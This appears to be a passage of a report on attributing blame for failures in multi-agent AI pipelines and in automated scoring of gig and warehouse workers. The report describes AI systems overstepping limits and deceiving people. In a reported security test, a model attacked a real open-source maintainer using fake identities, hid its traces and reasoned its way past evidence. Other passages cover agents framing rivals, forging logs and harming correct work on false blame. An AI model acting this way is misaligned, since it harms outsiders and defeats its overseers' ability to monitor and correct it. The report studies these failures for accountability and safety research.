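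Recipients sign for the messages they receive. At regular intervals, the system publishes a short code calculated from all the messages in that period. If anyone later changes or deletes a message, the record will no longer match the code. The monitor can therefore sort the evidence into messages that pass every check, messages that fail one, and messages that are missing.

A signature proves who sent a message, but not that it is true. If the delivery scanner's clock runs 20 minutes fast, the record will preserve a signed but incorrect time.

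### From the record to a verdict

Audita then analyses the messages that passed every check:

1. It discards any message whose promised effect didn't happen or played no part in the harm. In the order that two agents cancelled, this removes the dispatch agent's second command, which changed nothing.
2. It calculates degrees of responsibility with Halpern's 2015 definition. A required message that nobody sent counts as a possible cause, so the analysis can include an agent that stayed silent.
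3. It reruns events with each proposed cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
4. It reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately for each participant.

The separate findings matter most when one agent frames another. Suppose the dispatch agent holds an order for 20 minutes because a rival's courier will carry it.

| Finding | Dispatch agent | Rival's courier agent |
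|---|---|---|
| Duty | Release every order promptly | Deliver the orders it accepts by the usual route |
| Breach | Yes | No |
| Causation | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | The order is 20 minutes late | The order is 20 minutes late |

Both agents made the difference, but only the dispatch agent is culpable.

### What a dishonest agent can and cannot achieve

Du and Chen prove that framing, however clever, can't make a rule-following agent culpable. Their proof requires that the monitor can judge each duty from the agent's own signed messages, the required messages it failed to send, and the information it received. An accusation from another agent does not count as evidence of what the accused agent did. Arslan's auditor had no such rule and often repeated the agents' accusations.

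A second theorem covers agents that frame others. The operator states how a rule-following dispatch agent would have behaved, and the monitor reruns events with the dispatch agent behaving that way. If the order now arrives on time whichever courier carries it, the dispatch agent's actual behaviour made the choice of courier matter. Audita can then issue a certificate that names the dispatch agent and grades its part in the framing. Another theorem shows that dishonest agents can't use such certificates to convict an agent that kept to its duties.

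Deleting evidence can't fully clear a participant either. Suppose the record shows that two commands were each enough to cause an accident, so each author's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If someone deletes one command, Audita reports a range of 1/2 to 1 for the author of the remaining command, because the surviving evidence no longer rules out sole responsibility. The report also shows that a message is missing and who wrote it. A company that wants to protect the innocent can act on the lower figure, in line with the Blackstone rule.

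The last main theorem shows that if a monitor sees only the record, no standard can both clear all rule-following conduct and catch every harmful error. Suppose the supplier agent follows every rule, reasons consistently and still chooses the wrong street. Such a standard would have to clear the agent for following the rules and also convict it for the harmful error. To catch this error, the monitor would have to know the right street, which means doing the supplier agent's job correctly itself.

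Du and Chen follow negligence law and clear the agent. That is reasonable for setting a penalty, but an engineer still needs to know that the supplier agent chose the wrong street, so the causal finding has to stay in the report.

### Tests on a live pipeline

Du and Chen first tested Audita on agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work among three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned with the ones they had calculated. The error is the sum of the differences across the agents, so lower is better.

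| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties only | 0.159 |

Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because, when it had them, it blamed solvers for honest mistakes, which the researchers' own labels excuse. The labels are therefore based on the same view of fault as the best-scoring method. Without the agents' duties, Audita did no better than a method that changes one step at a time. The results show that a monitor should know the agents' duties if its users care about breaches, but they are weaker evidence that Audita would agree with an independent investigator.

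A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of 145 incidents, or 95%, although the researchers had expected few failures to have joint causes. Du and Chen give a range of 95–98% across three sets of runs, but their count for one set, 43 of 47, is only 91%. The share is high because the aggregator had a duty that, if met, would have prevented nearly every bad result. A pipeline without such a duty could have far fewer joint failures.

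The same issue affects Who&When. In 58.7% of its runs, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error, but the label names another agent. Whether the silent agent shares the fault depends on what it was supposed to check.

Audita's advantage over the Shapley value also varied with the model running the pipeline. Audita did better with the two larger models, but with the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

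### Accidents with no culprit

The second test, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a facility where people work alongside robots. Du and Chen based most of its situations on 42 public records of robot accidents. They took the case of two causes, each sufficient on its own, from legal and philosophical writing because none of the records included such a case. They calculated the correct verdicts by rerunning the simulation with different commands removed.

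Audita made no errors on the five main kinds of accident, while the best judges had an average error of 0.303. A separate program calculated the correct degrees of responsibility, so the perfect score is good evidence that Audita applies its definition correctly. But both programs use the same definition, so the test can't show that the definition is the right one.

Two kinds of accident had identical written records, but in one, a lock had stopped the second command from moving a robot. A method that reads only the transcript must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Audita got both right because its effect check also uses data on what the robots did.

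The most worrying result for ordinary judges came from 300 accidents that no participant had caused. The language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita blamed nobody. Arslan's auditor also accused nobody in thousands of clean runs where no agent had raised an alarm. One likely reason for the difference from the language-model judges is that nothing had gone wrong in those runs, whereas the judges' input showed that harm had occurred. The judges also ran on open models well behind the current best, so newer judges may answer "NONE" more often. An operator can check this by including blameless accidents when testing a judge.

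Judges also had trouble when the culprit's fault was a failure to act. In 74 further accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because a supervisor had not sent the required stop command. The agent controlling the robot had followed its rules. Judges blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a possible culprit. A monitor that draws its suspects from the agents in the log would leave that supervisor out.

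### Who writes the duties

When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, but the degrees of causal responsibility did not change.

In the order pipeline, suppose the dispatch agent waits 10 minutes so that one van can carry several orders. The delay breaks a rule that orders must be released immediately, but not a rule that vans must be kept full. Both rules are plausible, and a monitor can't tell from the log which one should apply. Du and Chen conclude that monitors should state the standard behind every verdict.

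That makes the choice of standard visible, but not necessarily fair. The theorems hold for any set of duties that the monitor can check from the record, including one that favours the company that wrote it. If the seller gives every courier agent a 10-minute limit that no courier can meet, Audita will correctly report a breach on every trip. Companies that share a pipeline therefore need to agree on the duties in advance, just as they need to agree on the variables in the causal model.

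### What the guarantees depend on

Du and Chen tested the guarantees by attacking the system. When they forged messages, Audita's verdict stayed the same. With an unsigned copy of the log, the same forgeries framed an innocent victim in all 450 attempts. They also had agents with valid keys frame a rule-following victim in 600 simulated incidents. The victim became a full cause every time, but Audita never found it culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests confirm that the program behaves as the proofs predict but don't show how it would handle other kinds of attack.

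The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **Exact reruns.** The operator must control the models and run each replay alone on an idle server. With a hosted model, Audita can only estimate the effect of a change from repeated runs.
- **A complete record.** Agents must influence one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, an average of 0.157 of the responsibility disappeared from view. Audita still blamed nobody wrongly, but it missed part of what the agents at fault had done.
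- **Secure keys.** If someone steals the courier agent's key, they can sign a breach in its name, and the record will support a false conviction.

The record also protects a message only after the system has sealed it with a published code. Someone who controls the live recorder could drop the message before then. Du and Chen suggest having several parties, such as the operator, the vendors and the insurer, sign each sealed section.

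The search for causes also becomes slow in complicated incidents. The search time roughly doubled with each added cause, from about one second with eight possible causes to 62 seconds with 14.

Most existing logs meet none of these conditions. On Who&When, which has no signatures and can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of runs. Judges using the same model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. The most useful parts of Audita for an operator with ordinary logs are therefore the habits it requires, such as writing down duties and checking that effects occurred. All the successful tests used software or simulated robots.

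### When the accusation causes the damage

Audita protects agents that keep to their duties, but a false accusation can push an agent into doing something wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks in which they either started with correct work or completed the work first. A later message or file falsely blamed that work for a problem. The agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

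In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found that there was no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage. The worst model damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the original work.

An agent in this position actually becomes a cause of harm through its own action, and it may also breach a duty. A careless monitor could produce the same result without any attacker. If the monitor wrongly blames the courier agent and tells it to fix the problem, the agent may change a route that was working, and the next late order will seem to confirm the verdict. Mao and colleagues didn't test monitors, but they found that accusations backed by authority were especially risky, and an agent may well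 treat a monitor as an authority.

A simple rule about evidence made the agents much less likely to accept false blame. A control in the software around the model used the benchmark's live signals and reduced the damage by 74%. A monitor can also lower the risk by asking the accused agent for its records before telling it to change anything.

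## What investigations of agent failures attribute to the agent and to its setting

In most of these experiments, researchers caused the failure or controlled the conditions around it. When an agent fails unexpectedly, investigators have to work out how much of the failure was due to the agent and how much to its setting, which includes its instructions, its tools, the test that scored it and the people who ran it.

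### Counting failures by type

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types under a scheme called MAST. Six annotators read 150 traces and built the categories from what they found. Three of them then labelled small batches separately, discussed their differences and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model, whose labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.77, then applied the scheme to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

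| Category | Share of labelled failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination | 32% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
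| Checking | 24% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Designers were not necessarily to blame for all of the 44% of failures in the first row, because MAST's system design category can include an agent's mistakes. If the courier agent ignored the address it was given, MAST would classify this as disobeying the task's requirements, which counts as system design even though the agent had clear instructions. Cemri and colleagues group failures this way partly because a better design can prevent many of them. When they rewrote the role instructions in one system, ChatDev, it succeeded more often with the same model. This shows that the design made a difference, but the model could still have been partly at fault, since a better model in the old design might also have succeeded more often.

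The shares also count labels, and one run can have several. If an agent repeats a step and a checker then passes a wrong answer, the run adds to two rows, although the repetition may have been harmless. MAST is therefore useful for deciding what to look for in a pipeline, but it can't show which failure ruined a particular run. The models in the study are well behind current ones, so the proportions have probably changed.

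Even with a single run, developers may be unable to tell whether they are looking at a real defect, an unlucky sample, a problem in the environment or a mixture of these (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*).

### Faults outside the model

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, instruct their judge to count a failure as a non-model fault if the environment was broken, the grader was wrong, a tool was bad or an instruction got lost, "even if the agent also stumbled". The judge must also find the first departure from what an ideal agent would have done, and ignore how the run ended.

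The judge was tested on 50 failed runs of a coding agent on tasks from many benchmarks. People had labelled the root cause of each failure. The records had a median length of 286,000 tokens and included configuration files, system logs and the grader's output as well as the trace. After its first verdict, the judge received three more prompts telling it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. In a control condition, the prompts only asked it to reconsider.

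With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the extra searching raised the F1 score (which accounts for both missed faults and false accusations, with 1 as perfect) from 0.471 to 0.608. The control, a request to think again, raised it only to 0.479. With GPT-5.5 as judge, both raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On the short traces of Who&When, where the judge had already read nearly everything, further prompting made GPT-5.5 perform worse.

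In one failure, a user asked a simulated personal assistant to schedule an event, email a friend about it and rearrange it if the friend proposed another time. The agent waited for a reply, received none and finished. The judge read the trace, decided the agent had given up too early and blamed the model. Two prompts later, the judge opened a configuration file and a log it had skipped. It changed its verdict after finding that the agent had waited for the whole period and the environment had never delivered anything.

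Mistakes like this one were common. In a separate analysis of the same 50 runs, Opus 4.8's first verdicts caught only 5% of the faults that people had traced to the benchmark. After one more prompt it caught 50%, and it never wrongly blamed the benchmark at either stage. A specialised auditing tool caught 83%, but about half of the faults it reported were false. These percentages imply that the benchmark was at fault in roughly 20 of the 50 failures and that Opus 4.8 at first recognised only one of them. An operator relying on those first verdicts would have blamed the agent for nearly every failure.

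The rule about non-model faults therefore protects an agent only after someone has found the broken part. In the scheduling case, the judge at first refused to blame the environment because it had no positive evidence of a fault there.

The rule makes sense for deciding what to repair, since people learn little about an agent from a broken test. But it can excuse far too much when used to decide whether the agent is culpable. A faulty instruction may explain why an agent couldn't finish its task, but it doesn't excuse whatever the agent did next.

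### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

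In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although it says several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, both common choices in tests of this kind. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. It hadn't thought models with alignment training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it gave no such instruction. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But AISI says the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they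 had what they needed to solve the task properly.

**What the model took to be true.** Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if the testers had invented them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

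The model decided to deceive the maintainer without being asked to. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Raj and colleagues' rule would classify any run derailed by the faulty prompt as a non-model fault, even one in which the agent attacked a stranger. Looking only at the attack would be the opposite mistake, because it would overlook the open internet connection, without which the agent could not have reached anyone. The testers' decisions and the agent's both made a difference. It is harder to determine whether the agent made an honest mistake about who was real.

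### Restarting the incident with different information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and edited it as if the agent had learned something different earlier. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated its tools' replies. In separate copies of the simulation, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

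In every version, the researchers replaced misleading words from the original summary, such as "persona". They then added clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications in place, it still prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 replays. An honest mistake about the maintainer can't explain this, because the agent continued in conditions where it identified the harm when asked.

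The researchers varied how many clarifications the summary contained and averaged over random selections of them, so the results don't show the effect of any single clarification on its own.

Järviniemi and colleagues separately tested adding a section to the 16 clarifications that told the agent not to attack the outsiders and to undo what it had already done. The agent then continued in only 3 of 25 replays. They stress that even this order did not always stop it, which is a fair concern. But the drop from 25 to 3 also suggests that a plain prohibition could have prevented most of the harm attempted from that point, and AISI's original instructions contained none. Any account of the causes should therefore include the missing prohibition, even if a well-behaved agent should not have needed it.

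The replays began when the attack was already under way, and the edited summary still listed it among the agent's next steps. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent would abandon a plan, not whether it would have begun one if it had known more.

### Was the mistake reasonable?

The researchers listed 15 arguments that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often Mythos 5 used each one in its answers to justify its view of the maintainer. In 90% of the answers, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a legitimate exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, which assumes that the testers intended the attack.

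Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues observed supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. In one set of 25 replays, Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. A separate model judged that in 18 of those replays, what the agent had seen pointed against a link between the maintainer and the test, and that in one it pointed towards a link. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped to complete tasks, but they lack the training information needed to test this.

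A monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasons can adopt the agent's mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Arslan's auditor similarly repeated the suspicions it found in agents' reports.

### Putting other models in the same position

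AISI built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident and gave them to eight models. If the setting fully explained the incident, any capable model should have behaved the same way. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
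| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Differences this large mean that the model mattered a great deal, but they are a less reliable measure of restraint. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it held back, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its history in about three-quarters of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may not carry over to real systems.

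The newer Claude models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training. That caution seems right, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same results.

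### Two investigations of one incident

AISI and Anthropic published their investigations on the same day in October. Both report the same main events and identify Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), while AISI's August figure is 10 in 122 (8%). The figures are consistent because Anthropic counted only runs of its own model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", so Anthropic did not attribute the whole incident to the test.

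Readers could still get different impressions from AISI's own publications. The August report says that AISI's design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree, and describes the faulty prompts and the lack of live monitoring. AISI (2026) presents the October investigation as a study of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. The full report says it considers only how alignment contributed. That is a legitimate choice of subject, but someone who read only the October report would learn much more about the agent's failings than about the testers'.

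How much an agent is at fault can depend on its setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These models have a better excuse than the AISI agents because the testers had given them false information. The AISI agents had real internet access by design, and Mythos 5 reached its false conclusion about the maintainer through its own poor arguments. That excuse weakens once the models in the four cases come across evidence that the systems are real.

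### Limits of incident reports

The investigators of these incidents had better records than most monitors will have. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning, and a few researchers at both organisations had the unredacted transcripts. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions. Mythos 5's behaviour did not match its answers, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

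Finding the incidents is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth case turned up there only when staff were preparing material for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. AISI learned of its own incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team might not have noticed less conspicuous misconduct, although AISI later reviewed all 122 runs.

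These cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary work, because they came from security tests with safeguards turned off and tasks that reward breaking into systems.

Both investigators had a stake in who was blamed, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model. They worked closely and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models under study, to classify what the models did. Both organisations published findings that reflect badly on themselves, which makes their accounts more credible. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an outside evaluation organisation, for independent review.

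## What workers and managers report about automated scoring

Unlike the investigators at AISI and Anthropic, a courier who gets a low score for a late order usually can't see the full record, which the company keeps. The courier has only an app and an appeal form. Evidence on how software scores people therefore comes mostly from interviews, small surveys and press reports. These sources are useful for understanding how the wrong worker gets blamed, but much less so for estimating how often it happens.

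Scoring is common. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports a survey of almost 4,000 people in 15 EU countries who work through online platforms, for example as programmers or teachers. About 78% said that a platform tracked their time, and between 71% and 76% worked under points or ratings. More than 40% could get a warning for work that the platform considered substandard, and 20–27% used platforms that suspend or remove workers immediately. About a third faced no such sanctions. The survey didn't cover couriers or drivers, and Eurofound gives no figure for how many workers had contested a score. In the US, The Shift Project's *Amazon Drives Low Wages* reports that 60% of Amazon's drivers and warehouse workers said technology monitors their speed and performance, far more than at UPS or FedEx.

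### Delays that began with someone else

When a kitchen takes longer than expected, the courier has to wait and the food arrives after the time the app gave the customer, who sees only the courier. Dumesnil (2026), in *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, describes this from experience. She is a technology policy researcher who delivered meals part-time for several months from November 2024. When a slow restaurant or a train crossing held her up, her rating and earnings suffered. Some customers took back their tips, and she noticed that the app offered her less work. She couldn't see how the app chose whom to offer orders, so she couldn't tell whether it was penalizing her or there were fewer orders that evening.

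*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, quotes a gig worker who accepted an order at 2:45 pm. The app set a pickup deadline of 2:43 pm, which had already passed, and then lowered the worker's on-time score. This is one anonymous post, but a company could prevent the fault it describes with a one-line check that the deadline is later than the time of acceptance.

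Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 platform workers in 13 US states, reached mostly through worker groups and social media. One of them drove in Houston for Amazon Flex, a service in which people book shifts to deliver parcels in their own cars. He set off an hour late because his warehouse was running behind. He worked past the end of his shift and delivered everything except one parcel, whose address he couldn't reach. Amazon then lowered his standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk", the lowest of four levels, which can lead to removal. He explained this by email, to no effect. Amazon's formula isn't public, so the drop may have been caused by either the lost hour or the undelivered parcel, neither of which was his fault by his account.

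The platforms hold much of the data they would need to tell whether a courier caused a delay. DoorDash, for example, tracks its couriers' routes and records when they pick up and drop off each order. If it used the time each courier reached the restaurant, it could subtract the wait and work out what share of late orders no courier could have delivered on time. No platform appears to have published that share. Human Rights Watch asked seven companies for data on pay, ratings and other matters in 2022, and none provided any.

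In a warehouse, a similar delay shows up as idleness. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) studied Amazon's US warehouses over two years by following three online communities of workers and interviewing 16 people, each from a different site. Each worker must meet a required rate in items per hour, and a scanner records the time between items. When a conveyor stops, a packer has nothing to scan, so the packer's rate falls, and after a few minutes the system starts to log "time off task".

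Suppose a packer who handles 200 items an hour loses 12 minutes to a stopped conveyor. The packer finishes the hour with 160 items and appears to be 20% too slow. A simple version of the hindsight baseline divides the 160 items by the 48 minutes when the conveyor was running, which gives 200 an hour. Much shorter stoppages can matter too. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers treated even 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance unless there was a good excuse. A worker who otherwise just met the rate would fall to that level after 2.4 minutes of stoppage in a ten-hour shift.

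Some workers protect their own scores in ways that could lower someone else's. A picker who gets a route with widely scattered items can log out of the scanner for five minutes. The system then gives the route to another picker, whose speed presumably drops. The effect is like that of the dispatch agent that sends its delays to a rival's courier, although the picker is trying to escape a bad route rather than make a colleague look slow. A monitor that compared the two pickers' rates would rate the one who logged out higher.

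Cheon and Erickson had no access to the warehouses or to Amazon's records, and none of their interviewees was a manager. People who post in online communities about their jobs may also have more complaints than their colleagues. The study is good evidence that stoppages count against some workers, but it can't show how many warnings those stoppages lead to.

Call-centre workers can be marked down for delays that customers or their employer cause. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) reports interviews with 34 workers, 22 in Britain and 12 in Greece, held during 2022 and early 2023. They worked for BT and Teleperformance, a company that runs call centres for other firms. BT scores workers on "adherence", or how closely they keep to their schedule. One adviser explained that the score drops when a call runs three to five minutes over, even though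 the adviser can't hang up on the customer. Another complained that BT wants short calls but makes experienced staff follow scripts that lengthen them.

### When a camera sees the wrong driver's mistake

Amazon began putting AI cameras made by Netradyne in its delivery vans in early 2021. The cameras look for events such as tailgating, missed stop signs and distracted driving, and each event lowers the driver's weekly score. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) draws on interviews with six drivers in five states and the owner of one of the small companies that employ Amazon's drivers, as well as internal documents containing the scoring rules.

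| Event | What triggers it | What drivers complained of | Limit for a delivery company's top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | Being 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front | Another car cut in | About 5 events per 100 trips |
| Stop signs and red lights | Passing a stop sign without a full stop, or crossing on red | The camera mistook other signs for stop signs, or the driver had stopped past the sign to see around a bush | 50 per 100 trips, with a red light counting as 10 |
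| Distraction | Looking down, or looking at or talking on a phone | The driver was checking a mirror | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |

The complaints describe two problems: cameras misread events, and the scoring penalises drivers for what other drivers do. A better camera would fix the first problem, such as mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign. But when a car cuts in, the camera may already measure the gap correctly. At 30 miles an hour, a 0.6-second gap is about 8 metres, so a van can break the rule the moment another driver pulls in front of it. A driver in Los Angeles said this happened whenever he needed to turn right. To judge him fairly, the system would have to check whether the other car had closed the gap and whether he then dropped back, both of which the video could often show.

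In *Building AI and Human Capital for Road Safety* (2023), bus drivers describe the same problem with collision alerts. Vehicles overtake and squeeze in front of the bus, which sets off the alarm. One driver said leaving a bigger gap doesn't help because someone will fill it. Drivers also said they sometimes ignored the alerts because they couldn't slow down and still keep to the timetable. Scoring them on safety alone would leave out the employer's part in those ignored alerts.

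Amazon's limits allow for some false alarms, but drivers may not benefit from that allowance. Vice describes messages, posted on Reddit, in which the owner of a delivery company told drivers they would lose their bonus over a single camera event. The owner had lost thousands of dollars over seatbelt violations. The limits also don't seem to account for where people drive. A van in Los Angeles traffic will probably have more cars cut in front of it than one in rural Oklahoma, so comparing their scores repeats the mistake of comparing couriers who collect from different suppliers.

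Amazon replied that the cameras make driving safer. It told Vice that accidents had fallen by 48% since the first cameras went in and following-distance events by 50%. Two years later it told Fortune (2023) that collisions had fallen by 35% across its network. Even if the cameras caused all of that improvement, they could still count other people's mistakes against drivers. The drop in recorded following-distance events is harder to interpret than the drop in accidents, because some drivers covered the cameras with stickers.

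Amazon said that its employees manually review every appealed event so that mistakes don't affect scores. Four drivers and the company owner said that appealing wasn't possible in most circumstances. The owner added that there were too many events to review, and too little chance of overturning one, to make appealing worthwhile. Both accounts could be true if few appeals reach Amazon. Vice's report gives no figures for how many events people appealed, how many Amazon overturned, or how many were wrong. An independent reviewer could estimate how many were wrong by watching a random sample of the videos, but nobody appears to have published such a check. The cameras and rules may have changed since 2021.

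### Bad ratings for an empty shelf

Customers give the ratings, but software determines how a rating affects the worker. Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, averages a shopper's last 50 ratings and offers the best-paid orders to the shoppers with the highest averages. In April 2021, a customer gave a Houston shopper one star because the store didn't have many of the items on the list. She told Human Rights Watch that she got fewer and worse offers the following week and needed two weeks to recover. By then she had fallen behind on her car payments.

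Much smaller differences may matter. A shopper in Michigan received two ratings of four stars out of five, and on the next Sunday she earned less than $150 instead of her usual $200. Shipt says it drops each shopper's lowest rating, so only one of the two should have counted. If all her other ratings were fives, her average would have been about 4.98. A customer can learn almost nothing about a shopper from a gap that small, but it can still move her below many others in a ranking. One slow Sunday is weak evidence that this happened, since demand varies from week to week.

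The platforms have tried to reduce these effects. Besides dropping the lowest rating, Shipt said in 2022 that it was testing a feature to ignore low ratings from customers who routinely give no reason for them. Instacart used to offer orders to its highest-rated shoppers first, but in May 2022 it began treating everyone rated 4.7 or above alike. It later gave priority to those in this group who also completed the most deliveries.

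None of these rules depends on who caused the problem, so they are easy to run and a shopper doesn't have to prove anything to benefit. But dropping the lowest rating helps a rude shopper as much as an unlucky one, and it does little for someone who regularly shops at a badly stocked store. Shipt also has an appeal form, which could let the company consider the cause, but Human Rights Watch couldn't establish how thoroughly it investigates appeals.

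No published study appears to have measured how much customers lower couriers' ratings for a restaurant's delay. A platform could easily measure this by comparing each courier's ratings on orders the restaurant finished on time with those on orders it finished late. Without that comparison, the workers' accounts show that customers sometimes blame the wrong person, but not how much this lowers ratings.

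### Getting a score corrected

The closest thing to an error rate comes from Human Rights Watch's survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty said a platform had deactivated them, meaning it had shut them out temporarily or permanently. Nearly half of the 40 said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate, and Dumesnil cites it as showing that nearly half of the cases were mistakes.

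The figure represents fewer than 20 people, and it counts workers instead of decisions. They could have been deactivated for anything from late deliveries to suspected theft. Human Rights Watch recruited respondents with the help of a drivers' association and couldn't check their answers, and it warns against generalising from them. Clearing a worker also doesn't establish that somebody else was at fault. But more than a third of the deactivated workers couldn't work out how to appeal, so some who did nothing wrong may never have been cleared. The true error rate could be higher or lower than the survey figure.

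Individual cases backed by documents are more convincing. In November 2020, Shipt told a shopper in Austin that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Human Rights Watch reviewed screenshots showing one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not having taken it, and she had to repeat it twice before she could work again. She estimates that she lost hundreds of dollars in a week.

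Warehouse workers can at least speak to a manager. If the system logs more than three to five minutes of idle time, the worker is presumed at fault and has to explain it, and the manager decides whether to accept the explanation. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that more than two hours of unexplained time would mean instant dismissal. Another said that managers sometimes believed him and sometimes gave him a warning for delays that weren't his fault. The system recorded an hour of a third interviewee's work as a break, and she thought herself lucky to be on good terms with management.

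Managers are scored too, and according to one worker, they often edit the records to hide hours that would make their department look unproductive. An investigator who relied on those records could be misled about the managers as well as the workers.

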